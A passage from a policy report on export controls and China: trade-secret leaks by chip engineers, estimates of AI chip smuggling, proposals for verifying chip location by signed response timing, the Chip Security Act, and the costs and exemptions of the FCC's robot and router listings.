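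Chen's ten-year sentence and another former TSMC employee's six-year sentence became final on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Two more engineers received sentences of two and three years. Tokyo Electron's unit has to pay NT$150 million (about $4.6 million), two thirds of it to TSMC.

The case went from first charges to final sentences of up to ten years in about a year, which is impressive. But prosecutors had three advantages that they would not have against an engineer who moves to Shanghai: everyone involved was in Taiwan, the company that received the secrets depended on TSMC for business, and the evidence was still in its cloud storage.

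### The former ASML engineers

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Most of the account comes from two unnamed people.

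The prototype was completed in early 2025 and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters published its story. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A machine that can print some chips would still need much more development before it could print them cheaply all day. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but EUV machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

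The team included recently retired engineers who were born in China. Recruits worked under false names, and China's wider recruitment drive offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. The prototype's progress supports this. Its light source works, and Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a Chinese research team on EUV light sources. The machine lags behind mainly because of its optics. ASML buys its optics from the German company Zeiss, and no one has reported that China had a comparable group of Zeiss veterans.

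The project is also trying to document the skills involved, which would reduce China's need for the veterans if it succeeds. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera over each desk records their work.

None of the American rules does much to restrain the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen. They did not work in the United States, and those who are Chinese or Dutch citizens are not US persons. They could break US export law by passing on American technology in ASML's designs, but enforcing that law would require proving the violation and catching them. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former staff. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in an American court against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, who then filed for bankruptcy and continued working in Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal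 action against the engineers in Shenzhen.

Dutch export rules cover controlled technology that someone sends abroad, including by email, but EU law has no equivalent of the deemed export. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia. The court could do this because sanctions forbid technical help to Russia, but the EU has no such sanctions against China. The Dutch government is preparing compulsory screening of people who work with sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. The screening would not apply to a retired engineer who already has the knowledge.

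### Know-how and the robot ban

The FCC's robot listing covers devices, so it does not restrict the movement of engineers or their knowledge. An American company may license the drawings of a Chinese humanoid robot, hire the engineers who designed it and build it in Texas. The robot counts as domestic if enough of its parts are American.

Other laws affect such arrangements more than the listing does. A Chinese partner that takes a stake in an American robot maker may face a national security review. An American company that sets up a joint venture with a Chinese one to develop AI for controlling robots must report it to the Treasury but does not need permission. University research is less restricted, because export controls do not apply if the researchers intend to publish the work and have accepted no secrecy conditions.

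For foreign engineers, immigration rules matter most. In September 2025, the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. The same month, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant under construction in Georgia. Many were there to install equipment that few Americans knew how to set up, and Hyundai expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two or three months. For a government that wants a domestic robot industry, one such raid can do more harm than relaxing a few rules on imported parts would offset.

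Foreign engineers can also create the exposure that the ban is meant to remove. Someone who works on a robot's update system can read its code and may have access to its signing keys. The risk depends on what that person can access, so the natural protection is for the company to limit access and have two people approve each update, whatever the engineers' nationality.

### China's limits on its own know-how

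American companies can learn from Chinese robot makers only if the Chinese government allows it. China has a catalogue of technologies that require an export licence, and the controls cover technical services as well as documents. It added recommendation algorithms in 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, and processes for making battery materials in July 2025.

In October 2025 China went further and barred its citizens from helping foreign rare earth mining and magnet-making projects without a license. The ban closely resembles the US persons rule. China suspended the ban for a year that November as part of the trade truce.

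China also uses informal pressure. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to the company and could not travel abroad freely. A few months later Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, reportedly recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its factories in India, after Beijing had discouraged companies from moving technology and skilled staff there. Foxconn could bring in Taiwanese engineers instead, but an American start-up that relied on Chinese engineers to teach it how to mass-produce humanoid robots might not find replacements so easily.

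Holding engineers' passports is a more reliable way for companies to stop them from taking their knowledge abroad than confidentiality clauses are. Democracies cannot adopt this practice without giving up a basic freedom, and it probably also discourages talented people from joining such companies or returning from abroad.

### Whether tighter rules would be worth the cost

There is good evidence that know-how helped China, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. CXMT had the outline of Samsung's recipe in 2016, yet prosecutors date its mass production of comparable chips to about seven years after its founding. Samsung took five years to develop the process. The recipe may still have helped CXMT, which started without a factory or experienced staff, but a chipmaker needs more than a stolen recipe. CXMT also bought patents from the bankrupt German company Qimonda and lawfully hired people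 from several countries. For EUV, the veterans may have saved China many years, but that will be clearer when the machine makes chips.

The obvious way to tighten US law would be to end the exemption for deemed exports. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the average processing time for all licence applications in 2025 at 62 days, so a new Chinese recruit might wait two months before doing the job, and the application might still be refused. Companies told BIS that such a rule would interfere with hiring and force out experienced staff.

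A licence requirement would not have prevented the two most important cases. The CXMT leak came from Koreans at a Korean company, and the ASML engineers worked in the Netherlands. Even when a Chinese national steals secrets in the United States, a licence requirement may not help. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. An employee with a licence could have copied the same files.

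Suspicion of researchers may also push them to leave. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that prosecuted a number of academics, often unsuccessfully. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Academics who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond. Still, if even a small fraction of these academics left for China, they would take more know-how with them than most thieves could.

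Broad rules based on nationality therefore seem likely to do the United States more harm than good. Narrower measures would do less harm. These include limiting who can see a complete process recipe, checking that companies' safeguards work, and prosecuting recruiters who ask for documents. Companies could also do more to keep their older engineers. Son and his co-authors suggest second careers in universities and at suppliers for experienced staff. A consulting contract for a retired lithography expert would cost ASML very little compared with the $250 million price of one of its machines.

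## Locating and disabling chips after export

Nobody tracks most AI chips after delivery, even though a chip has a serial number and a buyer and should be much easier to trace than an engineer's knowledge. BIS checks the buyer, the destination and the intended use before it grants a licence. If the buyer moves the chips to another country a year later, BIS and Nvidia may not notice.

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers, a few large distributors and numerous small resellers. As Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. The reseller itself breaks US law if it sends them to China, but BIS has to discover the violation and then enforce the law against a company abroad.

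The rule on rented chips also extended the licence requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS chose because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes that sales to customers with US headquarters are excluded if the supplier reports the transaction. BIS will now see more buyers before delivery, but the licence requirement doesn't show where the chips are afterwards.

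### How many chips reach China

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It uses two methods to estimate the total in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the 8-bit computing power of one Nvidia H100.

One method of estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China starts with the supply. Epoch added up almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. It reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, and this assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, an 80% detection rate would put the true total at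 just under 190,000, and a 10% rate would put it at 1.5 million.

The other method starts with the Chinese market, where reselling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. The supply method gave a median of 530,000 and the market method 700,000. Epoch then combined the two estimates.

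CNAS (2025) based its estimate for 2024 partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips, and called the listings data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
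| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips, but a $3.2 billion discrepancy is large.

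Few individual shipments can be traced in public records. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips among purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes (C4ADS 2026).

On Epoch's figures, smuggling could have supplied anywhere from about a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

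### Cases in court

In the largest case, prosecutors in 2026 charged three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. According to Epoch's summary of the allegations, $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that could not have used so many, and it passed most of them on through brokers. Prosecutors gave a specific figure for only part of this, $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips.

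The best-established quantity is much smaller, at 1,776 H100s. These are thought to have reached China in a case where the Texas company Hao Global admitted to smuggling as part of a plea deal.

In the newest case, from California, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with paperwork that falsely stated who would use them. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip trafficking, notes that investigators in such cases pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, but that works only if they already suspect the buyer.

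Some chips are diverted before they reach a legitimate buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. Tracking Nvidia's products would not prevent this kind of diversion.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the November scandal, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch uses, reported that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage, in transit or lawfully resold.

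Megaspeed denies any diversion. It says BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia inspected it over six months and found no violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

The US government evidently still considers the matter open. According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later, and the Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations in server purchases.

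It is still unclear what happened to the 50,000 chips. After two years of investigation and several inspections, the number of chips in Megaspeed's buildings remains in dispute.

### Inspections abroad

BIS is a small agency for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, including one for South-East Asia, and they handled every kind of controlled product. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources.

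An inspector who reaches a data centre needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped to a customer, but not what is in a particular building today. Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly filled racks for an inspection with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch on a sample of the machines and have the chips identify themselves electronically.

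Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper alternative. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. The burden would be light, since data centres already replace chips that fail. It would also need surprisingly few requests. If a tenth of a company's chips have gone, 20 random requests have an 88% chance of including at least one of them:

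1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had left, requests to locate five chips chosen at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. To make such requests, BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, which it doesn't have.

### How a chip can show where it is

A satellite positioning receiver would be the obvious solution, but the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

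1. The factory gives each chip its own secret signing key, and the maker keeps the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and the random number rules out a reply prepared in advance.
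5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it. Several landmarks together narrow down the area.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction:

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delay.

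Suppose 5,000 chips are meant to be in a data centre in Johor, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply in under 20 milliseconds cannot have come from there through fibre. A chip in Johor should reply in a small fraction of that time. The check would be much harder in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to reply to a landmark in the same city within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and calculating the signature alone may take longer than that.

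Smugglers could not defeat a location check based on response time by leaving a small computer in Johor to forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. They could, however, exploit methods that estimate distance from typical internet delays, because a private fibre line is faster and makes a chip look closer than it is. Radio links are faster still, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

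### What the delay cannot show

A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but the owner can delay a reply on purpose, so a slow one is not evidence that the chip is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls the measurement one-sided. The study located one rented chip to within 79 km where there were many landmarks, but another only to within 298 km where they were further apart.

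A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or smuggled to Shenzhen. The method provides no information while chips are in transit, which is when smugglers usually divert them, although a chip that never appears at its destination would eventually attract attention.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different criticism, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who uses it. A chip may pass a location check in Singapore while a laboratory in Beijing uses it. That is true, but it is a reason to check customers too, which the rule on rented chips now requires.

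### Protecting the signing key

Checking a chip's location by timing its signed replies works only if the signing key stays inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a cheap computer in Johor could sign for a chip in Shenzhen, and the replies would arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Johor. If each chip has a different key, smugglers would have to extract every one, so a good design makes extraction slow and expensive even if it can't prevent it.

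The key needs to be in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read, and the firmware that uses it must be genuine. An owner who could install an old version with a known flaw might extract the key or make the chip sign anything. Nvidia's H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed. A separate module on the server's circuit board could hold the key instead and would be easier to add to existing machines, but a reply would then prove only where the module was, unless the module was firmly tied to the chip.

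The landmark servers need protection as well, since an intruder who controlled one could report any delay.

### Reporting, renewing and switching off

People often discuss location checks and "kill switches" as if they were the same thing. They need some of the same technology, but they do very different things to the chip's owner:

| Function | What happens to a smuggled chip | What a mistake does to a lawful owner |
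|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | It keeps working, and investigators get a lead | An investigator calls or visits |
| Refusing to renew permission | It slows down or stops when its current permission runs out | The chips stop unless someone corrects the mistake in time |
| Switching off by command | It stops at once, if the command reaches it | The chips stop at once |

In the middle row, the chip needs a signed permission that expires, much like the licence key for a design tool. As with robots, only this method works well on machines kept offline. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another method, in which a chip could restrict itself after detecting that it is in a forbidden area.

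*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers only location reporting. It treats locking or slowing chips as a possible later step that would need further mechanisms on the chip. Starting with reporting seems right. A reporting system that is wrong about one chip in a thousand would be a nuisance for the operator of a large data centre, but an automatic shutdown with the same error rate could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, because the chips depend on one another.

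Reporting would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, more cautiously describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that pings backed by physical inspections are the best available method, but that supporters have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent, BIS-certified organisation run the servers.

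### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. Under that version, whose main provisions Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have to impose the requirement within a year of enactment, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

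The bill's mechanism could be a location signal, a facility inspection or a company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. A reluctant administration could therefore comply with little more than extra paperwork. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, rightly notes that the inspections would be "periodic" under the bill, and that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The alleged Supermicro replicas are an example of such preparation.

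The bill would not create a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause against requiring a kill switch or making chips stop working outside a set area.

Supporters have since attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it along with two other chip bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, that the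 House could vote within days, and that the Megaspeed scandal helped the chip measures gain momentum. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, and it was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. It may help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler will not install it. To be useful for enforcement, it would have to be compulsory, or at least a condition of buying more chips.

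The software weakens the argument that tracking can't be done. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

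### Security, trust and chips kept offline

In an August 2025 statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", Nvidia argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages. In 1994 a researcher found a flaw that let users defeat that access.

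The security argument is strong against a remote kill switch, as it is against a compulsory off switch for robots, but much weaker against location reports. An attacker who broke into the reporting system would learn roughly where chips were and could perhaps falsify some records, but the chips would keep working. Advanced chips already contain keys that identify them, so adding location reporting would be a fairly small change.

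Trust is a more serious commercial problem. A government in the Gulf or Europe may not want the United States to have a map of its data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chip operators already track power use and temperature, which reveal more, and that a ping does not reveal the models or data on a chip. But customers may reasonably distinguish between sending such data to a supplier under a contract and sending their chips' location to a foreign authority. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would help, though BIS would still receive reports of missing chips.

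Smugglers can avoid location checks by keeping their chips offline, since a laboratory can train a model on a cluster with no internet connection. Supporters of tracking reply that a lack of response can still be a clue. If 5,000 chips registered in Johor stop responding in the same week, BIS can ask the owner to produce them. It probably won't recover them, but it can stop the owner from buying more. Losing access to new chips would hurt an importer that depends on regular deliveries, as the Supermicro scheme allegedly did, more than a front company that makes one large purchase and disappears. Chips already abroad would be largely unaffected unless their owners installed new firmware.

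Location reports would work best for directing a small number of inspectors. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites BIS's "extremely constrained resources", which limit what the agency can do with the leads. A single officer in South-East Asia could do little with a thousand alerts a month.

### China's questions about the H20

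China has used the idea of a kill switch against Nvidia. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier American controls, and Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth by the time Washington restricted it in April 2025. In July the Trump administration said it would allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

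The authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips.

The Chip Security Act was probably not the main cause of this lost business, though its opponents can cite the loss and the proposal did give Beijing a convenient argument. China wanted demand for its own chipmakers. In January 2026, with the American bill still pending, it relaxed its position and allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the much more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. A government that feared hidden switches would have been more worried about the H200 than the H20. The Institute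 for Security and Technology found in February that American sales of the H200 did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. Chinese buying seems to depend mostly on how badly companies need the computing and how much Beijing wants to protect Huawei.

The fear itself still has some effect. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, chips exported legally to China will also need a security mechanism, and Chinese officials will be able to cite a statute instead of a proposal.

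### ASML's machines in Taiwan

Remote disabling is easier to defend for chipmaking machines than for chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable ASML's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely.

An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML knows where every one is. Its engineers maintain them with spare parts that nobody else makes, and a machine would stop producing good chips fairly soon after ASML's staff and updates stopped coming. The company would therefore hardly need a remote off switch, which would mainly save time, though that could matter during an invasion. Nvidia, by contrast, sells millions of chips that can run for years without anyone from the company servicing them.

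The risk to other customers is also much lower if the function applies to a few identified machines and the owner agrees to it. TSMC has its own reasons to want its factories to be useless to an invader. But the team in Shenzhen that is trying to copy ASML's technology would still learn a great deal from a complete but disabled EUV machine.

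## Costs and exemptions for smaller buyers and producers

TSMC is important enough to settle what happens to its machines directly with its supplier and two governments, but smaller organisations have to accept the rules as they are. University laboratories and start-ups write software for foreign robots, farms and local police fly foreign drones, and rural internet providers give their customers foreign routers. In countries without an advanced chip industry, small cloud companies rent out American chips. Washington's restrictions burden all of these groups, although they are not the intended targets.

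According to the FCC, the robot listing does not affect sales to the federal government. A federal laboratory may therefore be able to buy a new foreign robot that a state university can't, unless a separate procurement law forbids it. This is odd for a security measure, since the federal laboratory probably has more to protect.

### What a robot laboratory costs

Unitree's low prices largely explain why American researchers use its robots. It launched the G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000. The basic version isn't meant for users who write their own control software, so laboratories buy the research version. American dealers sold that version in 2025 for roughly $40,000 to $70,000, depending on its hands and computer. The research version of the Go2 robot dog cost perhaps $15,000.

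American machines cost far more. Boston Dynamics put its robot dog, Spot, on general sale in 2020 for $74,500. The press has estimated the price of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, at around $250,000, and Agility supplies it mainly to warehouses and factories. The Californian company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, but designed it for housework rather than for running other people's software.

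For a laboratory with five humanoids and five robot dogs, taking $45,000 for a research G1, the bill looks like this:

| | Chinese robots | American robots |
|---|---|---|
| Five humanoids | $225,000 (G1) | $1,250,000 (Digit) |
| Five robot dogs | $75,000 (Go2) | $372,500 (Spot) |
| Total | $300,000 | $1,622,500 |

The American laboratory costs more than five times as much. The comparison is rough, because the prices come from different years and Spot and Digit are sturdier machines built for industrial work. But a researcher studying how robots learn to walk doesn't need that sturdiness.

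No laboratory has to pay the difference yet, because dealers can keep selling the G1. The cost will grow as the G1 gets older. In July 2025 Unitree announced a smaller humanoid, the R1, at about $5,900, just over a third of the G1's launch price a year earlier. If prices keep falling, American researchers could still be paying 2024 prices for robots from that year when a laboratory in Zurich can buy a better one for less.

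Researchers can also build their own humanoid robots. In 2025, a team at Berkeley published a design for a small, partly 3D-printed humanoid with less than $5,000 of parts. This works well for teaching and some research, but building robots leaves students less time to study them. Buying an open American humanoid at a price comparable to Chinese models has been difficult so far. K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up, took orders for one at about $9,000 and closed in November 2025.

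### The research allowance

A laboratory may be able to import a new model without an exemption from the listing. FCC rules allow imports of up to 4,000 unauthorized devices for testing, evaluation or product development, provided the importer doesn't sell them. The FCC can approve larger quantities in writing. The Foundation for American Innovation says the limit applies to each model separately.

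Four thousand humanoids is more than a quarter of all those Omdia counted worldwide in 2025. K&L Gates reports that the FCC proposed cutting the allowance for foreign-produced robots to 40, in the same July 2026 document that proposed signed software inventories.

The think tank supports the cut. It calls researchers' fears of losing access unfounded, since the allowance lets them continue to train software on new Chinese robots and take the robots apart. It also considers the present limit far too lenient. Most American demand for foreign humanoids comes from researchers, so the think tank expects the listing to have little effect on demand for Unitree's next generation. It thinks a limit of 40 would give American companies more reason to build a competitor.

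These arguments conflict. The ban gives an "American Unitree" very few customers if the allowance protects researchers and researchers are most of the market. If the cut creates those customers, it does so by making some researchers buy a robot they would not otherwise have chosen, or one that isn't on sale yet.

Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), thinks the ban could slow American work on physical AI in the near term by cutting start-ups and researchers off from future cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis adds that people in the American market have been learning what humanoids can do from cheap Chinese models, even if only through promotions and entertainment. He expects the ban to hold back the American humanoid industry more than the Chinese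 one.

A limit of 40 robots would be enough for a laboratory that wanted ten. It would be too low for a university where six laboratories each wanted ten, if the FCC counted the university as one importer. It would be much too low for a start-up that collects training data by having people steer hundreds of robots at once.

The allowance has other drawbacks even at 4,000. A dealer can't use it to stock a new model for laboratories to buy, so each laboratory has to import its own robots, deal with customs and perhaps send broken ones back to Hangzhou. It is also doubtful whether an undergraduate programming class counts as testing or product development.

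Some reduction in the limit seems reasonable, because a company that imports 4,000 camera-carrying humanoids for "product development" has created much of the exposure the ban is meant to prevent. But a limit of 40 looks too low while there is no American robot for researchers to switch to. A limit of a few hundred, falling once an open American model is on sale, would hinder research much less.

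### How conditional approval works

The maker of a new foreign-produced robot needs a conditional approval to sell it commercially, and buyers can't apply for one themselves. A Swiss company that sells 20 inspection robots a year in the United States may decide that applying isn't worth the effort, which would leave its American customers unable to buy its new models.

The Department of War decides alone. For routers, drones and power inverters, the Department of Homeland Security can also grant approval. Steptoe lists what a robot maker has to send in, which includes:

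- its ownership, including everyone with at least 5% of the equity, the nationality and residence of its directors and senior executives, and any foreign government influence or funding
- a full parts list with the origin of every component, the places of assembly and testing, and the share of the supply chain in each country
- any supplier that it could not replace, with a plan for what happens if that supplier fails
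- its reasons for not making the robot in the United States, and for choosing the country where it does
- a dated plan to start or expand American production, with a named person in charge and investment figures for the next one to five years

The department then weighs security risks, supply chain resilience and the company's commitment to American production. A robot maker that did not want to open an American factory would therefore have a weak application, even if its robots were perfectly secure.

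Applications for robot approval must arrive by 1 January 2028. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes this deadline as one way approval is harder for robots than for other listed products. Another is that robots have no list of trusted models. Drones have the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, and those on it are exempt from the ban until 2028. Unless the government extends the deadline, a foreign robot company founded in 2028 will be able to enter the American market only by manufacturing there with mostly American parts.

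Much of the cost of applying doesn't depend on how many robots a company sells. If lawyers and engineers spend $200,000 tracing parts and preparing the file, that is $20 per robot for a company that sells 10,000 and $2,000 per robot for one that sells 100. The production plan is a greater obstacle, because a start-up with 100 sales can't credibly promise a factory. K&L Gates also warns of backlogs after earlier listings, and a delay of several months could leave a small company with nothing new to sell.

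The FCC does grant approvals, however. Its notice of 9 September (FCC, 2026) approved four Husqvarna mowers and no other robots, 43 days after the listing. The first router approval had taken 22 days and the first drone approvals 85. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, records five more rounds of robot approvals between 18 September and 2 December. The September notice gives no end date for Husqvarna's approval, whereas router approvals mostly run for about 18 months.

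### Whether large firms get relief more easily

By 9 September, 21 router makers and 18 makers of drones or drone components had obtained conditional approval. Many of them are small. Miri Technologies got approval for a travel router and Gryphon for a router with parental controls, and most of the drone companies are little known outside the industry. TP-Link, one of the world's largest router makers, still had no approval (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). Its origins as a Chinese company are a likelier explanation than its size.

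Large companies received broader approvals. Netgear's first approval covered whole product families, and SpaceX's covers "Starlink routers" without naming a model. Broad approvals are worth more because they can cover new models. Nokia started with a single router on 15 May and had several product families approved three days later. Calix, a smaller American supplier to internet providers, started with one part number on 6 May and waited until 24 July for approval of its main product classes. This only weakly suggests that size helps, because the dates don't show when each company applied or what it asked for, and the list omits companies that were refused or never applied.

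Waivers for hardware changes are a better test because several groups made nearly the same request, to let their suppliers replace scarce memory chips and other parts in approved routers. The FCC received AT&T's request on 11 May 2026 and granted it four days later. The large cable companies' trade group asked on 2 June and got a partial waiver seven days later. It had argued that demand from AI companies was driving up the price of memory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Cable's Router Ban Waiver*. Verizon waited 15 days, according to the FCC's *Verizon Communications Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

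NTCA and ACA Connects, two associations of smaller providers, filed their own request on the day Verizon got its waiver. Their *Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes companies that are badly placed to cope with a sudden ban. NTCA's members had an average of 5,988 residential broadband connections each in 2025. Some order routers once a year, and others would need one to two years to replace all the routers in their customers' homes. The router listing came without notice, so they could not stock up beforehand. Many also depend on federal subsidies and must certify every year that they have not spent the money on covered equipment.

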